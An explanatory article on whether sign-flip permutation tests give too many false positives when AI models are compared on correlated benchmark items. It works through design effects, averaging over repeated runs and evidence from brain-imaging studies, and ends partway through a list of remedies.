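# Do sign-flip permutation tests give too many false positives when AI models are compared on correlated benchmark items?

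## What does a sign-flip test do when two AI models are compared?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. A sign-flip permutation test is used to judge whether the gap between two models' scores is larger than chance would easily produce. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed the test in 1935 for measurements on pairs of plants, and AI researchers now apply it to pairs of models. It makes few assumptions, but one is about how observations depend on one another, and brain-imaging researchers have found that the test gives too many false positives when that assumption fails. Benchmark questions often come in related groups, so the test could give too many false positives there too.

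Leaderboards often show model A scoring two points above model B on the same benchmark, and it can be unclear whether A is better or the gap is due to chance.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) scored nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, and GLM-5.2 finished 1.9 points ahead of Grok-4.5. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that the data leave plausible, ran from −1.6 to 5.4 points, so a true gap of zero is plausible.

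Each of those 160 tasks is an *item*, meaning a question or task on which every model in the comparison gets a score. A *run* is one attempt by a model at an item. Each model made eight runs at every item, and repeated runs differ because language models generate text partly at random. Items with a common source form a *family*. Here there are ten families of sixteen tasks, and each family draws on a different invented company with its own accounts and files.

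The models' scores depend partly on chance, because a second run may go differently and because other questions might have suited the models differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Even if neither model ever changed its answers, A's count would typically change by about five on a new set of 100 equally good questions, so B's lead of two means very little.

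### Paired differences and p-values

Both models answer the same items, so their scores can be compared item by item. The *paired difference* dᵢ is A's score on item i minus B's score on item i. With one run each and answers marked right or wrong, dᵢ is +1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. A question that is hard for everyone lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels in the subtraction. Because Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), the difference is less noisy when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items.

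Pairing the two models' results by item can greatly reduce the difference in accuracy needed for significance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points if the analyst ignores the pairing, and by about 8 if the analyst uses it. If the analyst also averages over many runs per item, the required difference falls to between 2 and 4 points.

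The *null hypothesis* is that the models do not truly differ. A *p-value* is, loosely, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. An analyst who declares a difference whenever p is 0.05 or less is working at a *nominal level* of 5%, which means that at most 5% of comparisons between truly equal models should come out significant. More exactly, a valid p-value falls at or below any threshold c with probability at most c under the null hypothesis (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). The *false positive rate* is the share of comparisons between truly equal models that actually come out significant. Statisticians call a test liberal or anti-conservative if this rate can exceed the nominal level. A large p-value shows neither that the models differ nor that they are equal.

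### The procedure

The sign-flip test gets its p-value from the paired differences alone.

1. Compute dᵢ for every item. If the models made several runs, average each model's scores on the item first.
2. Take the mean of the differences. This is the observed gap.
3. Toss a fair coin for every item, and on tails reverse the sign of that item's difference.
4. Recompute the mean, and note whether it lies at least as far from zero as the observed gap, in either direction.
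5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, often 10,000 or more, with fresh coin tosses each time.
6. Set p = (1 + number of draws at least as extreme) / (1 + number of draws).

Reversing the sign of dᵢ is the same as swapping the two models' names on item i. If the models are equal, the swapped data are as likely as the real data. The recomputed means therefore show how big a gap chance can produce from scores of these sizes.

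The added 1 in the formula counts the observed data as one of the possible arrangements. Without it, p can equal zero, which no valid p-value should do. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the version with the added 1 keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level, and warn that the version without it can reject too often. The error is small with many draws, but becomes noticeable with 25 to 100 draws or when the analyst uses a very strict threshold to allow for many comparisons.

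Each of n items can take two signs, which makes 2ⁿ patterns. When there are few items, a computer can go through every pattern instead of drawing patterns at random. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for comparing language models that does this for up to 12 items. Fisher did this without a computer for Charles Darwin's measurements of fifteen pairs of maize plants, which have 32,768 patterns.

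### Ten items by hand

Suppose models A and B each answer ten questions once. They tie on three, only A is right on six, and only B is right on one. The differences add up to 6 − 1 = 5, so A leads by an average of 0.5 per question, or 50 percentage points.

The three ties contribute zero whichever sign they receive, so they cannot change any of the recomputed means. All ten items have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns, but these are only the 2⁷ = 128 patterns of the seven disagreements, each appearing eight times over. The total reaches 5 or more in size when all seven signs agree, or when six agree and one does not. In A's favour there is one pattern of the first sort and there are seven of the second, and B's favour has the same number. The exact two-sided p-value is

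2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 16/128 = 0.125.

Even a 50-point lead is not significant at the 5% level on so few items.

The exact McNemar test, a standard method for paired right-or-wrong data, gives the same answer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare two language models for Yiddish. The test discards ties and compares the number of disagreements that favour one model with the distribution of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses. Randomly flipping the signs of the differences produces the same distribution. For example, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which compares a single model's behaviour under two experimental conditions, reports a McNemar p-value of 0.45 for disagreements split 5 to 2, and the sign-flip test gives 2 × (1 + 7 + 21) / 128 = 0.453. The two tests differ once scores include partial credit or averages over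 runs, because the differences then vary in size and McNemar's test ignores size.

The ten-item case also shows that coarse data can make false positives rarer than the test permits. With seven disagreements, p falls below 0.05 only if one model wins all seven, which gives 2/128, or about 0.016. The next possible value is 0.125. Equal models that disagree on seven items would therefore produce a false positive about 1.6% of the time, well under the permitted 5%. Hemerik and Goeman note the same tendency for discrete data in general. The effect fades as the number of disagreements grows.

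The same counting gives a p-value for a two-point lead, but only if we know how often the models disagree. On 1,000 items, a two-point lead means that A wins 20 more disagreements than it loses. If the models disagree on just 40 items, the split is 30 to 10 and p is about 0.002. If they disagree on 100, the split is 60 to 40 and p is about 0.057. If they disagree on 400, the split is 210 to 190 and p is about 0.34. Readers can't calculate p from a leaderboard that reports only the two averages, because it leaves out the number of disagreements.

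### When the 5% guarantee holds

The guarantee rests on a symmetry. Write sᵢ for the sign, +1 or −1, that item i receives. Under the null hypothesis,

(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ) must have the same joint distribution as (s₁d₁, s₂d₂, …, sₙdₙ)

for every pattern of signs that the test uses. In words, when there is no true difference, the joint distribution of all the differences must stay the same under every sign reversal in the test.

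This condition is enough because the test holds the sizes of the differences fixed and compares the real data with a list of all the sign patterns. Under the condition, the real data are a random draw from that list, with every pattern equally likely. The test rejects only when the real mean is among the most extreme 5% of the list, which happens at most 5% of the time. Hemerik and Goeman's proof also requires that flipping already flipped data lead back to the same list. The full set of sign patterns meets this requirement, but a hand-picked subset may not, and the test can then reject far too often or far too rarely.

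A test that flips each item separately is valid if the differences are independent of one another and each is symmetric about zero. They are symmetric if the two models' runs are independent and the *equal-behaviour null* holds. This is the strictest form of the null hypothesis, under which both models have the same distribution of scores on every item. "A right, B wrong" is then exactly as likely as the reverse. Dobriban (2021), in *Consistency of invariance-based randomization tests*, allows the noise to be distributed differently from one observation to the next, as long as it is independent and symmetric, so the test can include both easy items on which the models nearly always tie and hard ones on which they often differ.

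Independence matters because the condition concerns the joint distribution. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, require independence so that flipping one observation does not affect the others. For instance, if two items always favoured the same model, flipping only one would create a combination that never occurs in real data.

A t-test, the standard method for a mean difference, also needs independence. Its exact form further assumes that the differences are normally distributed with equal variances, which is false when they can only be −1, 0 or +1. Researchers like the sign-flip test because it requires neither normality nor equal variances and gives an exact guarantee for small samples. This advantage shrinks with many items because the mean of many independent differences is close to normal, and Wang accepts the normal approximation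 above about 100 questions.

### The flipping unit in current research

Anyone who runs the test has to choose a *flipping unit*, which is the run, item or family that receives one random sign as a whole. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) specifies both the procedure and the unit. The paper studies models that start to misbehave on unrelated questions after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. One comparison is between training on insecure code and training on the same code presented as teaching material. Both versions start from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the test compares two kinds of training rather than two rival products, but the arithmetic is the same.

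Nadaf measured how strongly the first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers, using 195 rows of test data from 75 distinct prompts. Nadaf treated each prompt, with its paraphrases and all the answers generated from it, as one unit, averaged within each unit, and randomly flipped the signs of the 75 resulting differences 10,000 times. The push was stronger for insecure code on 69% of the prompts. None of the 10,000 draws matched the observed mean, so the formula with the added 1 gave the smallest possible p-value, 1/10,001.

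Nadaf flips signs by prompt because answers to the same prompt share its topic and difficulty, and argues that counting them separately would overstate how much information the data contain. In another part of the study, 5,200 judged answers came from only 8 prompts. Eight units allow 256 sign patterns, so a two-sided sign-flip test on them could never give a p-value below 2/256, or about 0.008, whereas flipping the 5,200 answers individually would set no practical lower limit. *FDE-Bench* (2026) likewise flips whole families of related tasks when it compares AI agents.

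The choice of unit can also change the test's outcome on the same results. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compares ways of drawing varied answers from a model, and runs the test once with a sign for each question and once with a sign for each of 100 sampled pools. In one comparison with K-means, a standard clustering method, the question-level test found no significant difference in recall for either variant of the new method, while the pool-level test found a significant difference for both. The question-level test bears on whether an advantage would carry over to other questions, and the pool-level test on whether it would recur with fresh pools on the same questions.

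## Why does dependence between observations break the test?

Positive correlation between the paired differences makes the sign-flip test reject too often. The mean difference varies less under random sign reversals than it does by chance, so ordinary gaps between models look exceptional.

Suppose a benchmark has two items about the same passage, and one model gets both right while the other gets both wrong. If each model is equally likely to be the one that gets them right, the mean difference is either +1 or −1, with a variance of 1. Flipping the sign of each item's difference separately gives means of +1, 0, 0 and −1, with a variance of only ½.

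Each difference in this example is symmetric about zero, so symmetry alone does not guarantee exact control of false positives, although *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), a protocol for judging small improvements in AI models, states that it does.

### The covariances that flipping removes

Let σ² be the variance of a single paired difference and n the number of differences. With the differences held fixed and the signs fair and independent, sᵢ² is always 1, while the product sᵢsⱼ for two different items averages zero. The cross terms in the squared sum therefore drop out:

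variance of the flipped means = (1/n²) Σ dᵢ² ≈ σ²/n.

The real mean has a variance with cross terms in it:

Var(d̄) = (1/n²) [Σ Var(dᵢ) + Σ Cov(dᵢ, dⱼ)],

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items. If the differences are independent, every covariance is zero and the two variances agree. If differences from the same family tend to favour the same model, the covariances are positive and the flipped means vary too little.

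The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the correlation between two paired differences from the same family. It is also the share of the differences' total variance that lies between families, which is how *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it for medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. In a family of m items, each difference has m − 1 companions and a covariance of ρσ² with each. When all families have m items and different families are independent,

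Var(d̄) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Statisticians call the factor D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ the *design effect*. Here we treat the families as draws from a wider population on which the two models perform equally well on average.

Giving all the items in a family the same sign preserves the covariances, because sᵢsⱼ is then 1 within the family. In *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, Andreella, Goeman and colleagues (2024) prove a large-sample version of this for regression models. They argue that the family totals are independent with mean zero, and that reversing the sign of such a total does not change its variance.

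### From the design effect to a false positive rate

With many families, the real mean and the flipped means both follow nearly normal distributions. A test at the 5% level then rejects when the observed mean lies more than 1.96 standard deviations of the flipped means from zero. The real standard deviation is √D times larger, so that threshold is only 1.96/√D real standard deviations away. The false positive rate is therefore about

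2[1 − Φ(1.96/√D)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With D = 1 this gives the promised 5%. With ten items per family and ρ = 0.1, D is 1.9, the threshold sits at 1.42 standard deviations, and about 16% of comparisons between equal models come out significant.

| Items per family | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 10% | 16% | 31% |
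| 20 | 7% | 16% | 25% | 45% |
| 50 | 11% | 29% | 42% | 62% |

Even a correlation too small to notice can greatly raise the false positive rate when a family of items is large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example with ρ = 0.01. The correct standard error is about 1.04 times the naive one with 10 people per group, 1.41 times with 100, and 3.31 times with 1,000. By the formula above, these multipliers give false positive rates of about 6%, 16% and 55%.

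Dividing n by D gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. *APEX-Accounting* has ten families of sixteen tasks. If the paired differences within a family had a correlation of 0.1, D would be 2.5, and the 160 tasks would carry as much information as 64 independent ones. Flipping the signs of all 160 differences separately would then give a false positive rate of about 22%. That figure is rough because ten families are few for a normal approximation.

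When families differ in size, the false positive rate is higher than their average size suggests. The m in the formula becomes Σm²/n, the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of items, which gives large families more weight. For example, a benchmark of 100 items with nine families of 5 and one of 55 has an average family size of 10 but an effective size of 32.5. At ρ = 0.1, its predicted false positive rate is about 34%, compared with 16% if every family had 10 items.

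Simulations from neuroscience agree well with the formula. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, simulated experiments on 50 clusters, such as animals, with up to 105 treated and 105 untreated measurements from each. The treatment had no effect on average, but its effect varied slightly between clusters. A t-test on the individual measurements gave false positive rates of up to about 20% for the smallest variation they tried and about 50% for the largest. For paired differences, those settings correspond to ρ of about 0.012 and 0.07, for which the formula gives 19% and 50%. A paired t-test on the cluster means had the correct false positive rate.

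### Why more families do not help

Both variances contain the factor 1/n, so their ratio doesn't depend on n. Adding more families tends to bring the real mean closer to zero, but the spread of the flipped means shrinks at the same rate, so it remains too narrow by a factor of √D.

*Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) reports the same pattern in regression simulations. With independent errors, a test using ordinary standard errors rejected a true null hypothesis about 5% of the time. With clustered errors, it did so 38% to 49% of the time, and the rate did not fall as the number of clusters rose from 10 to 15 to 20.

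Permutation tests have the same problem in long time series. Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series*, studied tests that shuffle the explanatory variables in a regression. As the series gets longer, the real distribution of the estimate and the permutation distribution both approach normal curves centred on zero, but their variances generally differ. The false positive rate can therefore stay far too high no matter how long the series is.

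Spreading the same number of items over more families lowers the false positive rate. At ρ = 0.1, the predicted rate for 1,000 items is 42% with 20 families of 50 and 16% with 100 families of 10. Writing extra variants of existing questions raises the rate.

### Repeated runs entered as separate observations

The same formula applies when an analyst runs each model R times per item, pairs run 1 of model A with run 1 of model B and so on, and flips the sign of each pair's difference independently. Model A tends to do better across runs on an item that suits it, so the differences from one item are correlated. The design effect is 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between two runs' differences on the same item.

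With 16 runs per item and a correlation of 0.2, D = 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4. The threshold falls from 1.96 to 0.98 standard deviations, and the false positive rate is about 33%. At the same correlation, the rate is 60% with 64 runs, 79% with 256 and 89% with 1,024. D grows without limit as the number of runs increases, so the threshold, 1.96/√D, approaches zero and the false positive rate approaches 100%.

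*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why false positives rise in the same way when researchers repeatedly re-split one dataset. Even if two models perform equally well over the whole population, one will almost certainly do slightly better on any finite sample. Repeating the splits measures that chance difference more and more precisely, so a test that counts every repetition as a new observation will eventually find it significant.

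*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting whether a cheaper version of a model has lost accuracy, considers the extreme case in which every rerun gives identical answers. The reruns add no information, but counting them as new observations can make the p-value as low as the analyst likes. In the earlier ten-item comparison, A won six disagreements and lost one, which gave a p-value of 0.125. Entering the same answers twice makes the split 12 to 2 and lowers the p-value to about 0.013. Entering them three times lowers it to about 0.0015.

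Many evaluations have enough runs for this to matter. Kübler and colleagues note that in autumn 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran AIME25, a set of 30 competition math problems, ten times per model. An analyst who flipped the signs of the resulting 300 differences separately would have a false positive rate of roughly 24% if the run-to-run correlation were 0.2.

The size of that correlation depends on the models and the items. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of one model on one problem was 0.744, which gives D ≈ 4. Confidence intervals that ignore this dependence should then be too narrow by a factor of 1.99 for predicting scores on new problems,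 and Zhou and colleagues measured a factor of 2.05.

Those correlations are for single models' scores. Differences between two models' scores usually correlate less from run to run, because much of an item's difficulty cancels. If two models each have a run-to-run correlation of 0.744 and their chances of passing correlate at 0.9 across problems, the differences correlate at only about 0.2 from run to run. If their chances correlate at 0.5, the differences correlate at about 0.6.

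Averaging each item's runs before flipping removes the error. The averaged difference for one item has variance

σ²(1 + (R − 1)ρ)/R,

which already includes the covariances between its runs. The flips then work on the averages themselves, so their reference variance is right as long as the items are independent of one another. Kübler and colleagues take this route. They used it for an OpenAI evaluation suite that attempts each question 24 times, with eight runs at each of three levels of reasoning effort, and reduced those runs to one score per question before flipping signs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives similar advice for planning a study: researchers should count statistically independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, rather than raw responses.

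Any correlation between different items in a family remains after averaging over runs. For example, ten questions on one passage still give ten correlated differences, however many runs each question gets.

### Negative correlation and skewed differences

Dependence can also make the test too cautious. Suppose every question appears twice with its two answer options in opposite orders, and model A always picks the first option while model B always picks the second. A wins one version and B the other, so the two differences cancel. The observed mean difference is zero every time, but the means computed after random sign flips still vary.

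Negative ρ makes D smaller than 1. With ten items per family and ρ = −0.05, D is 0.55 and the false positive rate drops to about 0.8%, but the test also misses more real differences. Negative correlation within large families has to be slight. Because a variance cannot be negative, ρ cannot fall below −1/(m − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten items.

Positive dependence between two samples can also make a test conservative, meaning it rejects too rarely, if the analyst ignores the pairing. Hollander, Pledger and Lin (1974), in *Robustness of the Wilcoxon Test to a Certain Dependency Between Samples*, proved that this happens in large samples when a rank test meant for two unrelated groups is applied to paired measurements that tend to be high or low together. An unpaired comparison of two AI models on the same items is conservative for the same reason.

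Skewed differences violate the symmetry condition even when every item is independent. For example, if model A beats model B by 0.1 on 90% of items and loses by 0.9 on the other 10%, the models are equal on average. But in a random sample of ten items, there is a 35% chance that A wins all ten. Every difference is then +0.1 and the test returns p = 2/1,024, so the false positive rate is about 35%.

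This error shrinks as items are added, unlike the error from dependence. Independent differences have no covariances for sign flipping to remove, so the flipped means have about the right variance, and with more items the distributions of the flipped means and the observed mean both become nearly normal. With 100 items from the same example, the false positive rate is about 7%. Winkler and colleagues found in simulations that sign flipping needed larger samples to come close to the nominal level when errors were skewed. The error can occur with partial credit or scores averaged over runs, but not with single runs marked right or wrong, because a mean difference of zero then makes +1 and −1 equally likely.

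### The t-test and the Wilcoxon test share the fault

A paired t-test has the same problem. Its squared standard error is s²/n, where s² is the sample variance of the differences. This estimate omits the same covariances as the variance of the flipped means, and the two variances are almost equal when the mean difference is near zero. The two tests will therefore usually agree, but their agreement is not evidence that either is valid.

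The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is in effect a sign-flip test on ranks. It ranks the differences by size, adds up the ranks of the positive ones, and compares the total with what would be expected if independent fair coin tosses decided the signs. Zeng and colleagues found that this test and the paired t-test both averaged about 19% false positives when ten results from overlapping splits of one dataset were treated as independent.

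Older calculations for measurements taken in sequence show the same pattern. *N = 1 Designs* (Toothaker, Banz and colleagues, 1983) cites 1971 work by Gastwirth and Rubin on tests with a nominal level of 5%. When neighbouring observations correlated at 0.4, the true false-positive rate was 14% for both the t-test and the Wilcoxon test, and 11% for the sign test, which uses only whether each difference is positive or negative. The variance argument also gives 14% for a one-sided t-test at 5% if the correlation fades with distance as 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on, which makes the design effect 1.4/0.6 ≈ 2.33. The sign test's rate is slightly lower because the signs of two correlated measurements correlate less than the measurements do.

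A correction of this size can change a conclusion. *The effect of dependence between observations on the proper interpretation* describes a comparison of a broker's commissions on days with and without a new share offering. The p-value was 0.02 assuming independent days, but close to 0.09 after allowing for correlation between successive days. That change corresponds to a design effect of only about 1.9, the same as for ten items per family with ρ = 0.1.

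Permutation alone does not protect a test against dependence between observations. According to *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020), shuffling observations to test for zero autocorrelation (no correlation between successive values) can produce an error rate "shockingly different from the nominal level, even asymptotically". Observations with zero autocorrelation can still depend on one another in other ways, and shuffling destroys that dependence. In simulations from *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020), t-tests that ignored clusters rejected a true null hypothesis too often, while a permutation procedure designed around the clusters did so at most 6.4% of the time, within simulation error of 5%.

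## What did brain-imaging researchers find when they checked sign flipping?

Brain-imaging researchers have found that sign-flip tests give too many false positives in two situations. The first is when the people in a study are related, because their measurements depend on one another but the test flips each person's sign separately. Tests on unrelated people can also give too many false positives if the same artefact, such as a signal from a large vein, appears in many of their scans.

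### Simulated twins and siblings

Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, simulated small family studies with no true effect. One design had nine families of four siblings (36 people), and another had nine families of three siblings (27 people). Each family included a pair of identical twins. The researchers tested whether a measurement, such as the thickness of the brain's outer layer at one point, rose with an explanatory variable (a *regressor*), such as height. The part of the measurement that the regressor does not explain is the *error*.

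The heritability, a number between 0 and 1, controlled how similar relatives were. At a heritability of 0.8, identical twins correlated at 0.8 and other siblings at 0.4. Winkler and colleagues set the heritability separately for the errors and for the regressor. For each combination, they generated 500 measurements, tested each with 500 random sign patterns, and repeated this 500 times, for a total of 250,000 tests.

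The table gives the false positive rates at a nominal level of 5% when every person received a separate sign. The "formula" columns come from the previous section's variance argument, adapted to regression, and are not results from the paper.

| Heritability of errors | Heritability of regressor | 36 people, simulated | 36 people, formula | 27 people, simulated | 27 people, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
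| 0.8 | 0 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.7% | 10.5% | 10.1% | 9.9% |

The false positive rate rose only when both the errors and the regressor values were correlated between relatives. Flipping each person's sign separately removes the covariances between relatives, as it does for items in a family. In a regression, each pair of relatives adds to the variance the product of their error correlation and their regressor correlation. If either correlation is zero, the pair adds nothing, so flipping their signs separately does no harm.

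With a heritability of 0.8 in both, a twin pair adds 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and any other pair of siblings adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A family of four contains one twin pair and five other pairs, so the design effect is

D = 1 + 2 × (0.64 + 5 × 0.16)/4 = 1.72.

Winkler and colleagues apparently used one-sided tests, since they used a one-sided threshold to set effect sizes in their simulations of true effects. A one-sided test at 5% has its threshold at 1.645 standard deviations instead of 1.96, so the formula gives 1 − Φ(1.645/√1.72) = 10.5%, compared with a simulated rate of 10.7%. The formula is within about 0.3 percentage points of the simulated rate in every row, so the missing covariances are enough to explain the excess.

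### Why a test of a mean is more exposed

A comparison of two AI models tests whether a mean difference is zero. In regression terms, the regressor is 1 for every observation, so it is identical within every family. Each pair of observations therefore adds the full correlation between its errors. This means that dependence in the paired differences is enough by itself to raise the false positive rate.

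For the same families of four at a heritability of 0.8, the design effect for a mean would be

D = 1 + 2 × (0.8 + 5 × 0.4)/4 = 2.4.

By the normal approximation, flipping people separately would then give about 14% false positives in a one-sided test of a mean, compared with 10.5% for the slope. The rate for a mean would be about 21% in a two-sided test, which model comparisons normally use. For the 27-person design, D would be about 2.07 and the two-sided rate about 17%. These figures for a mean are calculations, not simulation results from the paper, and nine families are few for a normal approximation.

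### Exchangeability blocks

Winkler and colleagues then repeated the tests with sign flips restricted according to family structure. When heritability was 0.8 in both the errors and the regressor, the false positive rate fell from 10.7% to 5.2% with 36 people and from 10.1% to 5.0% with 27.

The restricted test uses *exchangeability blocks*, which are sets of observations whose dependence the test has to preserve. Observations are exchangeable if rearranging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Relatives are not freely exchangeable with strangers, because moving one twin into another family would produce data in which twins no longer resemble each other. In their 2014 paper on permutation tests, Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues let the analyst rearrange either whole blocks or the observations inside each block, but not both in one test.

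The 2015 method allows blocks within blocks. In the 36-person design, for example, the analyst may swap identical twins with each other, the other two siblings with each other, and whole families with other families of the same make-up, but may not swap a twin with an ordinary sibling. The analyst describes these rules as a tree and marks which branches can be swapped.

Sign flipping is simpler. In these designs, all members of a family get the same sign, so nine families allow 2⁹ = 512 sign patterns, while 36 separate signs would allow about 69 billion. Families are not swapped with one another, so they can differ in size and make-up. Benchmark data can be nested in the same way, with runs inside items and items inside families. If items within a family depend on one another, all the items in that family are flipped together.

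To define the blocks, an analyst needs to know which observations may be related, but not how strongly. This is useful because correlations are hard to estimate from a few families. The test also stays valid when the analyst treats independent observations as dependent. When Winkler and colleagues simulated independent, normally distributed errors and flipped signs by family, the false positive rates were between 4.9% and 5.3%.

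In their simulations with strongly skewed errors, flipping people separately generally rejected too rarely when the errors or the regressor were independent, but too often when relatives were alike in both. Flipping by family was conservative in all cases. Skewness can also make a sign-flip test reject too often, as in the earlier example of a model that wins narrowly on most items.

### What flipping by family costs

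Flipping families instead of people reduces *power*, the probability of detecting an effect that really exists. With independent data and a moderate true effect, power fell from about 45% to about 41% in both designs.

Winkler and colleagues also measured the loss of power in other family structures, using a significance level of 1/16 so that even very small designs could reach it. With five families of three, power fell from about 42% to 38%. With 518 people in 212 family units, it fell from 49.5% to 49.4%. The loss is therefore mainly a problem when there are few families, and it nearly disappears when there are hundreds.

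Power falls further when relatives are alike. At a heritability of 0.8 in both errors and regressor, the test that flipped by family detected the effect about 32% of the time in the 36-person design. Flipping people separately gave a significant result 49% of the time, but the two rates can't be fairly compared because flipping separately also doubles the false positive rate. Winkler and colleagues struck such figures out of their results. Thirty-six people in nine families of close relatives provide less information than 36 strangers, and the p-value from flipping by family reflects that.

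### Four findings that disappeared

Winkler and colleagues also used real data from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-scanning study that recruited many twins and siblings. They looked for relations between body size (height, weight and body mass index) and the area or thickness of the brain's outer layer at thousands of points. All of these traits run strongly in families, with an estimated heritability of 0.72 to 0.74 for body size, 0.87 for total brain surface area and 0.90 for average thickness. Both the measurements and the regressors were therefore dependent within families, the condition that produced too many false positives in the simulations.

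This analysis shuffled people instead of flipping signs, but the same principle applies. Shuffling people without regard to family gave four significant associations, even after correction for the number of points tested. For example, taller people appeared to have a larger surface area in part of the left anterior cingulate, a region near the middle of the brain. None of the four associations remained significant when the shuffling preserved the family structure.

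Those associations came from real data, so nobody knows for certain whether they were false. Winkler and colleagues think they probably were, partly because earlier studies had not reported them. Restricted shuffling also reduced power by only about one percentage point in simulations with this family structure. But the four regions were tiny, and two were single points. A standard correction for running six analyses would have removed all four even with free shuffling. The example shows that the choice of blocks can change published conclusions, but the simulations are much better evidence about the error rate.

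### Scans of people who had no task to do

The other finding comes from *Cluster failure* (2016), in which Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson ran three million group analyses on real brain scans of 499 resting volunteers (198 in Beijing, 198 in Cambridge and 103 in Oulu). They used the scans as *null data*, meaning data known to contain no true effect.

Functional MRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In an ordinary study, volunteers alternate between a task and rest, and researchers estimate how strongly each point in each brain responds to the task. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson instead analyzed scans using invented schedules for a task that nobody had done. One schedule alternated ten seconds of activity with ten seconds of rest, and another had two seconds of activity followed by six of rest. They estimated each volunteer's response to the invented task, drew random groups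 of volunteers, and counted how many group analyses reported a significant result anywhere in the brain.

The researchers ran two kinds of group test. A one-sample test checks whether the average response in one group differs from zero, and its permutation version flips signs. A two-sample test checks whether two groups differ, and its permutation version shuffles people between the groups. Only the one-sample test resembles a comparison of two AI models on shared items.

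The researchers flipped signs by person, so every point in one person's brain map received the same sign. This is sensible because one volunteer's brain activity should not affect another's. But within a single person's scan, each image resembles the one before. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) recall that permutation tests had worked well only in some cases in their earlier work on single scans, mainly because of this correlation over time.

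The 2015 paper, an early version of the study, used data from 396 people from Beijing and Cambridge. Permutation gave valid results in all the two-sample tests but in only 60% of the one-sample tests. Sign flipping requires responses to be symmetric about zero, and the authors suspected that these were not.

### The better-known failure of cluster inference

*Cluster failure* is better known for a different result, about methods that do not use permutation. Many imaging studies look for clusters of neighbouring points that all pass some cutoff, then test whether a cluster is larger than chance would produce. The common software packages based this test on a theoretical model of smooth noise. With a loose cutoff of p = 0.01, those methods reported a false cluster in up to 60% of analyses instead of the intended 5%.

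The main cause seems to be the correlation between points in the same brain. The theoretical model assumes that this correlation fades with distance along a Gaussian curve and that the images are equally smooth everywhere. In real scans, the correlation extends much further and smoothness varies across the brain. Flandin and Friston (2017) reply in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the theory was meant only for strict cutoffs, and that the usual cutoff of p = 0.001 gives acceptable error rates in two-sample tests.

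A permutation test does not require specifying the shape of this correlation. It treats each person as an exchangeability block, giving the person's whole brain map one sign or moving the whole map between groups, which preserves the correlation between points.

The choice of method can greatly change the p-value in a real study. In the 2015 paper, one cluster from a dataset on how people process words and objects had a p-value of 0.018 by a theoretical method and 0.249 by permutation.

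Two later results confirm that the cluster methods and sign flipping fail for different reasons. In *Reply to Chen et al* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols compared one-sided and two-sided versions of the two-sample test. Permutation kept the nominal false-positive rate in both, while the theoretical methods did worse in the two-sided version. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), they found that cleaning the scans fixed sign flipping but left a theoretical method in the software package FSL with too many false positives.

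The same paper shows why two-sided tests worsen the theoretical methods' problem with false positives. A two-sided test at 5% consists of two one-sided tests at 2.5%. Halving the nominal level should halve the number of false positives, but in 18,000 analyses it reduced them by only 12%.

The researchers estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 published functional MRI studies had used the theoretical methods with the loose cutoff. This is not a count of studies in which sign flipping failed.

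### Signals from veins

*Cluster failure revisited* also describes the search for the cause of the one-sample failures. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols tried six remedies for sign flipping:

- transforming the data to make them less skewed;
- using a form of regression that limits the influence of outliers;
- testing in both directions instead of one;
- raising the number of variables that correct for head movement from 6 to 24;
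- replacing sign flips with the bootstrap, which resamples people at random;
- adjusting for the average signal of the whole brain.

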